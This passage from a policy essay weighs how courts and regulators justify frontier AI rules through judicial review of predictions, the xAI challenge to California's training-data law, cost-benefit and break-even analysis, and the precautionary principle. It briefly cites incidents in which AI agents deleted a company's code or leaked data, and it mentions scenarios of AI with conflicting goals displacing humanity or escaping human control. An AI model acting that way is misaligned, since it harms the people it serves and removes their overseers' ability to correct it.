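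The Act's categories have been compared with a British safety principle under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". This is usually read to mean that a company must keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice required for further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. That standard contains a value judgement in favour of safety. In Alexy's terms, the burden would outweigh safety only when the quotient was well below 1.

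The method suits a particular AI system in a known setting better than a general-purpose model. A hospital can describe its own patients and software, but the maker of a frontier model would need scenarios for millions of users and would have to estimate more premises as a result. The approach should make a forecast easier to criticise, but there is little reason to expect it to make a forecast about attackers' intentions reliable.

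### How closely European courts check a prediction

When a law's effects are uncertain, the German Constitutional Court reviews the legislature's prediction at one of three levels of intensity. It may ask only whether the prediction is evidently wrong, ask whether it is plausible, or examine its substance intensively. These levels correspond closely to Alexy's three grades of reliability. The court set out the three levels of review in 1979, when employers challenged a law that gave workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Nobody knew how the law would affect those companies.

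Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has three standards for reviewing a legislature's predictions, from lenient to strict. It chooses among them based on the subject, how reliable a judgement anyone could form, and the importance of the interests at stake. In 1979 it applied the middle standard to the Codetermination Act and upheld the law, because the legislature had consulted the available evidence and reached a defensible view. It added that the legislature might have to correct the law if the prediction proved wrong.

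Two of those factors can conflict for frontier AI. Courts have reason to review a rule leniently when it is hard to know what models will do, since they cannot demand knowledge that nobody has, but a severe restriction on companies or researchers favours stricter review.

Mougan and colleagues cite three judgments on the discretion that European Union courts allow regulators in complex technical assessments. The earliest, *TU München* (1991), began when a Munich university imported a Japanese electron microscope and asked for relief from customs duty. The Commission refused because it believed a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission "must have a power of appraisal" in complex technical evaluations.

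The university still won. The court held that wide discretion makes procedural safeguards more important. An authority must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. The Commission had not let the university put its case, had barely explained its decision and had relied on advisers who had not shown that they knew the relevant fields.

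The Court of Justice took the same approach to economic forecasts in *Gauweiler* (2015) and *Weiss* (2018). Both cases concerned European Central Bank programmes for buying government bonds, and economists disputed the programmes' effects. The Court accepted that the bank had to make forecasts and technical choices, checked whether it had made manifest errors and given adequate reasons, and upheld both programmes.

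In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused to follow *Weiss*. It objected that the Court of Justice had not checked whether the central bank had weighed the programme's wider economic effects, such as those on savers and house prices. The German judges thought the proportionality test no longer limited anything when applied with so little scrutiny. The two courts disagreed about how much of the balancing a court should verify when experts make the forecasts.

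These cases suggest that a provider contesting a demand for one more evaluation under the AI Act should challenge the Commission's process first and its forecast second. A court could well ask whether the Commission had considered a cheaper evaluation, heard the provider's objections and explained why it rejected them. It would probably not decide for itself whether a model could help bring down a power grid.

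### Predictions in American courts

American courts usually choose a level of scrutiny based on the kind of right a law restricts, and that level determines how they treat the legislature's prediction. They are most lenient with ordinary economic regulation. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A plain duty to test a product would normally fall under this standard.

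Laws that restrict speech have to meet a higher standard. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, cable companies challenged a 1992 federal law that forced them to carry local television channels. Congress had predicted that many local stations would otherwise lose their audience and decline. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to.

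In 1994 the court said that Congress's predictions deserved substantial deference, because legislators often have to forecast events without complete evidence. But it required Congress to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and sent the case back for more fact-finding. It upheld the law in 1997, by five votes to four, on a much larger record.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how far this deference can go. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to the American market. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on some 170 million American users, and the challengers argued that the government had not shown that China was doing so. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law because the government had reasonably inferred from substantial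 evidence that China might collect the data. The case involved national security and a foreign adversary, so an ordinary AI safety law might not receive as much deference.

Strict scrutiny shifts the burden of uncertainty to the government. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children by citing studies that linked the games to aggression and invoking *Turner*'s deference to legislative predictions. The Supreme Court refused to extend that deference to a content-based restriction on speech. It held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that ambiguous proof was not enough. A rule based on a forecast as contested as most forecasts of AI misuse might survive under *Turner* but would probably fail under *Brown*.

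### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A pending case over California's AB 2013 may decide which of these standards applies to AI transparency laws. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned it. Like the state frontier laws, AB 2013 compels companies to publish information, so a ruling on that requirement could affect those laws too, even though it does not deal with catastrophic risk.

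Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law unlawfully compels it to speak and discriminates by viewpoint, that it destroys the value of the company's trade secrets, and that its terms are unconstitutionally vague. The speech argument matters most for other laws because the other two depend more on the details of AB 2013.

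In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers choose among competing models. Someone who wants to use a model for medical questions, for instance, may want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data.

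Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case on advertising. Under that test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He also considered the more lenient standard from *Zauderer* (1985), which covers compelled statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. But he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising.

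The choice left the law vulnerable to later evidence, which might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. For that reason, Bernal found a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win. The fairly modest disclosure law survived its first court test, but the state had not yet proved that disclosure works.

Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom". The two sides are asking for different amounts of proof.

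| Standard | What the state must show | Position in the xAI case |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters want it |
| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI wants it |

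Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI itself likened training data to ingredients when it argued that the data was a trade secret. It answers the objection that the company has no commercial reason to publish the summaries by noting that tobacco sellers have no commercial reason to disclose health risks either. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also calls for a relaxed standard where a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

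xAI relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit in 2024 blocked part of a California law on social media. That law made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. As Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) explains, the court treated the reports as non-commercial speech because they would reveal a company's opinions on contentious issues. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that the source and size of a dataset are facts. That seems right for most of the twelve topics, though xAI disputes two that ask about the "intended purpose" of its system and of its data cleaning.

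The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and referred to recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the parties could still contest its validity whoever wins.

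### How much proof a frontier transparency law may need

California could win on AB 2013 and still have trouble with its frontier law, because the climate ruling that the judges mentioned upheld only some of California's disclosure requirements. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel found the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions probably unconstitutional, along with a separate law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk.

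The Ninth Circuit treated reports on a company's own emissions as commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. The court applied strict scrutiny to reports on the emissions of suppliers and customers, and California's lack of relevant evidence of a reduction counted against the state.

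The risk reports failed for a reason that bears more directly on AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court objected to making companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and make normative assessments of how climate change should influence their business. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* recounts that one judge asked at the January hearing how a company could discuss its strategy and risk management without making evaluative judgements. California answered that disclosing a risk does not mean endorsing a policy, but this did not persuade the majority.

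Frontier transparency laws cover both facts and judgements. The tests a developer ran and their results are facts about its own operations. How likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe is a prediction, and whether that likelihood is acceptable is a value judgement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, so a challenger could argue that it resembles the climate-risk law more than the emissions law.

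California could reasonably answer that a frontier developer describes the dangers of a product it designed and sells, while the climate reports concerned outside events and a company's response to a political controversy. Product warnings have long contained predictions of harm. The analogy is weaker where a warning benefits the public more than the buyer, because Judge Bernal's reasoning depended on helping consumers choose. For example, a model could be useful to its customers but dangerous to a hospital that has no part in choosing it.

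If a court applied *Zauderer*, a state could probably defend its frontier law by reasonably explaining why the information matters. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would need evidence that publication directly advances safety, though the court might defer somewhat to the state's predictions. Under strict scrutiny, it would need something close to proof that publication prevents harm and that no less restrictive measure would work. No state is likely to have that proof soon, since the first of these laws took effect only in January 2026.

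Supporters of AB 2013 expect to win but worry about the consequences of losing. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the brief supporting California, told Transformer that the chance of an xAI victory was "probably pretty low". Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, warned that repeated requests for injunctions could switch disclosure laws on and off unpredictably while AI capabilities advance.

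The doctrine might also make it easier for a state to defend a duty to test models than a duty to publish opinions about their risks, even though testing costs a developer more. The climate-risk law failed partly because California could have regulated emissions directly, and the same reasoning could apply to AI. The advantage of testing rules would shrink if courts came to treat a model's outputs as the developer's own speech. A state could also require companies to send their risk assessments to a regulator in confidence. Such a rule might meet less resistance, since xAI itself distinguishes reports to a government from public disclosure, but outsiders could no longer check the forecasts.

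## Justifying a rule by costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis measures a rule's burdens and benefits in money, so that a regulator can see which is larger. The last step of a proportionality test also weighs burdens against benefits, but without a common unit. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the regulator's task is to maximise net benefits subject to constraints, or to reach a chosen outcome at the lowest cost. On that view, officials must weigh any restriction on AI against the innovation it might prevent.

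### Putting a price on a risk

Suppose a rule makes one kind of catastrophe less likely. Its yearly benefit is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss:

benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here p₀ is the chance of the catastrophe in a given year without the rule, p₁ is the chance with the rule, and L is the loss if it happens. A rule that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 3% to 2% a year has a benefit of $100 million a year. The cost is what companies spend to comply, plus the value of lost innovation. If the rule reduces several dangers at once, the analyst adds up the benefits.

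To include deaths in the loss, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US government generally uses $10 million, according to Gilson (2026), though some agencies now use a higher figure.

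Analysts also discount future losses, counting them for less the later they occur. At 3% a year, a $1 trillion loss a century from now is worth about $52 billion today. At 7% it is worth just over $1 billion. The discount rate can therefore determine whether a government acts on long-run dangers, but it matters little for a warning like the British one about an attack within two years, because even at 7% a loss two years away keeps 87% of its value.

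### What American guidance asks when benefits have no number

As Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells them how in Circular A-4. The 2003 edition is in force. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, and the Trump administration restored it in early 2025. Robinson dates the reversal to January, when the president ordered it, while *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* and *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) date it to February.

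According to the National Law Review, the 2003 edition recommends discount rates of both 7% and 3%, while the 2023 edition dropped the 7% rate and used 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects more than a century away. The restored 2003 guidance therefore gives less weight to distant catastrophes.

Under the 2003 edition, an agency that cannot quantify an important benefit should describe it, explain why it has no figure, and carry out a break-even analysis. In this analysis, the agency estimates how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The Department of Homeland Security has used the method for counterterrorism rules because it had no reliable estimate of the yearly probability of an attack. Regulators face much the same difficulty with AI misuse.

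Circular A-4 applies only to federal agencies. Congress, California, New York and Illinois can pass laws without a cost-benefit analysis, and none of the American frontier laws described earlier had to be justified by one.

### A break-even example

Suppose a testing rule costs $50 million a year, or about $3.3 million for each of 15 developers. Consider first a catastrophe that kills 50 people and does $1 billion of damage, which is close to the severity threshold in California's statute. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths add $500 million, for a total loss of $1.5 billion. The rule then breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of such a catastrophe by about 3.3 percentage points ($50 million divided by $1.5 billion).

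The next table repeats the calculation for larger catastrophes. The last column adds an invented $500 million a year of lost innovation.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Cut needed if the rule costs $50 million | Cut needed if it costs $550 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths, $1 billion of damage | $1.5 billion | 3.3 points (1 in 30) | 37 points |
| 1,000 deaths, $10 billion of damage | $20 billion | 0.25 points (1 in 400) | 2.75 points |
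| 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | 0.005 points (1 in 20,000) | 0.055 points |

A rule cannot reduce the chance of a catastrophe by more than that chance. Someone who puts the yearly chance of the smallest catastrophe at 1% must therefore reject the rule, even if the test would prevent every such catastrophe. If the test prevents only half of them, the yearly chance without it must be at least 6.7% for the rule to break even. For the catastrophe with 100,000 deaths, a test that prevents half breaks even at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

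The rule and its cost are the same in every row, so the result depends on which catastrophe is chosen. An opponent can choose the top row and a supporter the bottom one without either making an error. Analysts should add up the rows, since one test may reduce several dangers, but the two sides can still disagree about how much the rule reduces each one. Suppose it cuts the chance of the smallest catastrophe by 1 percentage point, worth $15 million a year, and the chance of the largest by 0.0035 percentage points, worth $35 million a year. The rule breaks even, but 70% of the benefit comes from a change in probability too small to observe.

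### Jones on spending to reduce AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied the same reasoning to the possibility that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or just under 6% of GDP per head. Jones's paper, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, gives a spending figure of 5% of GDP a year if the danger falls within the next two decades, though the figure depends on how well the spending works.

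The calculation above assumes that the spending removes the whole 1% risk. If it removed only a tenth of that risk, the most worth spending would fall to about 0.6% of GDP.

Jones then built a model in which the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of spending can all vary. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if the welfare of future generations was given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year. Gilson reports that the optimal amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP across 10 million simulations and exceeded 20% in some scenarios. In about a third of the simulations, the optimal amount was zero because the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to reduce it.

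If the average is 8% and a third of the cases are at zero, the rest average about 12%. The 8% figure therefore averages two very different recommendations, and which one is right depends on facts that Jones had to assume. He acknowledges this and says he cannot give the exact number, but he claims that the right amount is far above current spending.

The result supports frontier rules only indirectly. Jones examined how much an economy should spend on reducing the danger, and someone could accept his answer but deny that a particular test reduces it at all. The zeros in his simulations include that possibility. But a $50 million rule would cost less than one six-thousandth of his 1% minimum, so for anyone who accepts his estimate of the danger, even a very small effect should be enough to justify the test.

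Jones also gives a reason for governments to be involved. Each laboratory may reason that the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it is better off continuing to compete. All of them could then prefer a slower pace, but none would slow down alone. Economists usually look for a market failure like this before they recommend regulation, because companies that bear all the losses from their accidents already have enough reason to prevent them.

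### Shulman and Thornley on catastrophe policy

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about a wider set of dangers in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They mainly use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chances over the next century at 10% for AI disasters, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war.

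If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 5 of every 9 people, so an average American's risk of dying in one in the next decade is about 1%, after a small correction for people who will die of other causes. Shulman and Thornley note that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

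Under Shulman and Thornley's definition of catastrophe, even small reductions in risk are valuable. Cutting the decade's risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 190,000 American lives in expectation, out of a population of 340 million. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $1.9 trillion. Many government programmes would pass a cost-benefit test on such figures, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more than they do now.

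The AI estimate makes up more than half of the total risk, and the paper calls it the most speculative of the three. The paper also concedes that the danger may be lower in this decade than in later ones. It argues that the estimates don't need to be accurate, because it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. This argument has some merit, since even if the true risk were a tenth of the paper's figure, it would still match the risk from cars, which governments regulate heavily.

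Shulman and Thornley also favor cost-benefit analysis for a political reason. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that adopted this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Counting only the present generation limits those sacrifices, and they believe it would still reduce existential risk by almost as much.

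### RAND's break-even question

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has examined less extreme losses. Its topic page *September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attacks* describes an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. This appears to be *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, in which Brian Jackson and David Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

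Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, points out that even the largest of these incidents would fall well below a national catastrophe. He expects them to become a normal feature of complex systems that rely on AI, and he worries that enough of them together could cancel out much of AI's benefit or even make its net effect negative.

Cost-benefit analysis works much better for frequent small losses than for rare large ones. A rule that costs $50 million would pay for itself by preventing ten $5 million incidents a year, and insurers could eventually count such incidents to check whether it had. But supporters of frontier rules can't simply claim this benefit, because a test of whether a model helps attackers may do nothing to prevent some of the incidents Jackson cites, in which agents deleted a company's code or leaked its data by mistake.

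### What AI rules cost to follow

The best-documented official cost estimates are for a different kind of rule. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examines two parts of California's privacy regulations and one proposed federal rule on advanced models.

| Rule | Subject | Official estimate per company | Official total |
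|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | Personal data | 120 hours in the first year, about $6,800 | $207 million in the first year, then $31–62 million a year |
| California automated decisions | Consumer notice and opt-out | 240–360 hours in the first year, about $21,900–32,800 | $835 million in the first year, then $125–250 million a year |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Advanced models and computing clusters | 333 hours a year if it covered 15 companies | 5,000 hours a year |

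The California totals are large because the privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. The $207 million figure is the average of three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of those businesses must comply. A frontier law would cover perhaps a dozen companies and require far more of each, so neither the California total nor the cost per company can be used to estimate its cost.

Rinehart also gives ten-year totals, but they look about ten times too high. Using the official figures, he puts the risk-assessment rule at $4–7 billion over a decade. But $207 million in the first year and $62 million in each of the next nine add up to less than $0.8 billion, even before discounting.

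The federal proposal is the only one of the three aimed at frontier developers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security drafted it under President Biden but never put it into force. It would have required developers above certain technical thresholds to report to the government every quarter. The bureau estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year but did not convert the hours into dollars. At about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, the total would be roughly $500,000 a year. Trade associations called the 5,000 hours a serious underestimate. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, or up to $12 million for 15 companies.

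Even at $12 million, the reporting rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance of the $1.5 billion catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. At $500,000, a cut of only 0.03 points would be enough. But it is quite unclear whether a quarterly report would prevent anything by itself.

Rinehart tried to improve on the official figures by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year, compared with the official 120. For the federal rule, ChatGPT gave 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, compared with the official 333. He takes this as a sign that governments underestimate the hours, though he calls all such estimates "heroic". This is weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of actual compliance work, and their answers for the federal rule, the only frontier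 rule, differed by a factor of four and fell on both sides of the official number.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides better evidence that official numbers are unreliable. In 2018 it reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burdens. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart does not estimate the cost of testing a frontier model or protecting it from theft, though both probably cost much more than reporting. A developer knows what it spends on these tasks, but it has a reason to quote a high figure to a regulator. It would also have done some of this work without the rule, so only the additional work counts as a cost of the rule.

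### Why lost innovation is hard to count

Lost innovation is harder to measure than compliance costs, which appear in financial accounts, because it consists of products that were never built and discoveries that were delayed.

The test described earlier delays each model by three weeks. If a new model would give its users benefits worth $10 billion a year, they would lose about $580 million during the delay, more than ten times the $50 million compliance cost in the worked example. But customers still have the previous model during those weeks, and if it provides 90% of the benefit, the loss falls to about $58 million. The loss from delay could therefore be slightly more than the compliance cost or more than ten times as much, depending on how much better the new model is. One reason the developer wants to release the model is to find that out.

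Researchers can sometimes measure lost innovation after a rule takes effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps available on the Google Play store left the market after the EU's general privacy law took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by half. Lost innovation would be harder to measure in frontier AI than in a market with millions of apps, because a handful of developers sell the same models almost everywhere, leaving no large group of unregulated companies to compare them with.

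A rule that prevented 1% of the British committee's £400 billion in growth would cost £4 billion a year by the end of the decade, and one that prevented a hundredth of 1% would cost £40 million a year. Nobody has good evidence for either percentage, so the range of possible costs is wide.

Safety rules may also protect some innovation. Jackson argues that companies and countries should care about AI's benefits minus the harm from incidents. If a serious attack would lead hospitals to abandon AI for several years, a rule that prevented the attack would preserve the benefits of using AI during those years. This is plausible, but it is another forecast, and a defender of the rule shouldn't count the benefit without evidence that customers react this way.

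A rule that prevents some deaths can also lead to others, for example by delaying new medicines. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones found that people might reasonably accept a much larger existential risk if AI also greatly extended their lives than if it only made them richer. An analysis would be biased towards regulation if it put a value on every death a rule prevents but counted the medicines it delays only as lost revenue.

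### Impact assessments in practice

The European Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing several options and their likely effects. In its April 2021 assessment for the AI Act, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost a further €3,000 to €7,500. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the estimate does not cover frontier models.

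The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one during negotiations. A 2016 agreement between the institutions lets those two bodies decide whether a substantial amendment needs its own assessment, and neither appears to have published one for this chapter. The European duties most relevant to frontier AI therefore seem to have become law without an official estimate of their costs and benefits.

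The same complaint arose in 2026 over the AI Omnibus, a law that relaxed the Act. It postponed many duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and some until August 2028. In a joint position, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and groups including Amnesty International object that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and provided no robust impact assessment or public-interest consultation.

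The European Commission had presented the changes in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) as a technical simplification of limited scope. Its guidelines require a full assessment only if a proposal is likely to have significant effects and there is a real choice between policies. The legislators added in the recitals that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, and that the changes would clarify the rules without reducing protection.

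These reasons answer part of the complaint. A duty that companies do not yet know how to meet may protect nobody, so postponing it could save money without much loss of safety. But EDRi notes that systems sold before the new deadline may escape the full duties unless their makers substantially modify them. The recitals give no figure for this possible loss of protection or for the heavier burden. EDRi also criticises relief for companies with up to 750 employees, since a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its products are. The legislators justified that relief mainly by the administrative burden on those companies, which covers only the cost side of the comparison.

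In the United States, the White House office that reviews cost-benefit analyses sees a rule only after an agency has proposed it. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that the office can therefore stop or soften a bad rule, but rarely asks whether an agency should have acted on a danger it ignored. He thinks neglect is far more likely to cause a catastrophe than careless regulation is. He proposes that the office lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and look for measures worth their cost. As a precedent, the office sent agencies "prompt letters" during the George W. Bush administration, urging them to consider particular actions. Livermore says the office is already overstretched and would need more money from Congress.

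### Objections to the method

A rule can pass a cost-benefit analysis even though the people who pay for it are not the people who benefit. Economists usually defend this by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, although nobody makes them do so. With frontier AI, the developer and its customers pay for a safety test, while the people it protects may be hospital patients who never used the model. Someone who believes that a company has no right to endanger strangers will still want the test even if it costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

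The usual reply is to report separately who gains and who loses. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 calls for this, and the rescinded 2023 edition gave fuller guidance on it. Separate reporting helps readers see an unfair result, but they still need a view of fairness to judge it. Jackson leaves most distributional questions out of his scenarios, though he acknowledges that one part of a population may receive the benefits while another bears the costs.

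The problem is worse when the harm occurs abroad. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 tells agencies to focus on effects within the United States and report foreign effects separately. If criminals used an American model to shut down an Australian hospital, the main federal analysis of a testing rule would include the developer's costs but not the patients' deaths.

Another objection is that the worst imaginable outcomes dominate the calculation. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each loss ten times larger is five times less likely. The expected yearly loss is then $10 million from $1 billion disasters, $20 million from $10 billion disasters, and $40 million, $80 million and $160 million from the next three sizes. A rule that cut every risk by a fifth would be worth $14 million a year if the largest loss counted were $100 billion, and $62 million if it were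 $10 trillion. A rule costing $50 million a year would therefore pass only if the $10 trillion loss were counted. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in work on climate change that under some assumptions such a sum has no limit, so society should apparently give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

Shulman and Thornley's approach counts only the deaths of people now alive. Livermore criticizes this limit because adding up the values of individual lives leaves out all the future lives that extinction would prevent. Whether to count those lives is a value judgement, and it can change the total more than any improvement in the forecast. Analysts should apply whatever limit they choose to the benefits of AI as well. It would be inconsistent to include a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but exclude a one-in-a-million chance that a delayed model would have prevented a pandemic.

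Critics also say the method invents precision. A figure such as 8% of GDP looks like a measurement, but it depends on probabilities nobody measured. Break-even analysis is the best reply because it doesn't require a probability. An official only has to judge whether the likely reduction in risk is above or below the break-even threshold, and can publish the result for several catastrophes so that readers see which one the case for the rule depends on.

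That reply works best when the threshold is fairly high. Officials can sensibly argue about whether a test would prevent a $1.5 billion attack every 30 years. They can compare past cyberattacks, measure what new models add, and ask how many attackers have the skill to use them. Experience will help only slowly, since with a yearly chance of 1 in 30, there would still be a 71% or so chance of ten years in a row without such an attack. For the catastrophe with 100,000 deaths, the threshold is 1 in 20,000 a year. No existing evidence can distinguish a reduction of that size from one ten times smaller, which would be too small to justify the rule's cost.

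## Justifying a rule by precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for dangers that nobody can estimate well enough for a cost-benefit analysis. It holds that serious possible harm may justify action before anyone has established scientifically that the harm will occur. The principle, which regulators first applied to the environment, has a weak and a strong version.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is not a reason to refuse to act. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Under the strong version, the developer must show that an activity is safe before starting it. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature comes close to this, saying that activities "should not proceed" if their potential adverse effects are not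 fully understood.

The weak version of the precautionary principle would let a regulator require developers to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, even though experts dispute the danger. Under the strong version, every new model would stay off the market until its developer had shown that it would not help attackers, even if the regulator had no evidence that it might.

### The case for precaution about AI

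Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, defends the weak version in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). The paper responds to computer scientists' argument in *AI Snake Oil* that policymakers should disregard estimates of extinction risk because no past event resembles human extinction by AI. Tokson replies that governments already regulate on rough estimates, for example on climate change and pandemics. He thinks that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy whose worst-case outcome is least bad. He concedes that a rule could still be a mistake if the innovation it blocked was worth more than the harm it prevented.

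Tokson also argues that the estimates have some basis. He divides the extinction scenario into three parts: someone builds AI that exceeds human abilities generally, its goals conflict with those of humans, and it displaces humanity. Each part has partial precedents, such as programs that beat people at chess and Go, a system trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data, and the many species that humans have wiped out. Multiplying the probabilities of the three parts gives an estimate for the whole scenario.

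The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the three probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, their product is 1%. If each could be half or twice as large, the product could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. That range supports Tokson's claim that the risk is not trivial, but it would be of limited use to an official who needed to know whether the risk exceeded 1%.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They conclude that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law, because treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and the oceans adopt it and later ones extend it to chemicals and biotechnology. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions where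 the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and his co-authors combine this duty with the right to life, which would let people bring complaints to human rights courts.

Some advocates of precaution compare AI to climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's UN ambassador said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is strongest for an AI system that humans could no longer control, because they might have no second chance to correct it.

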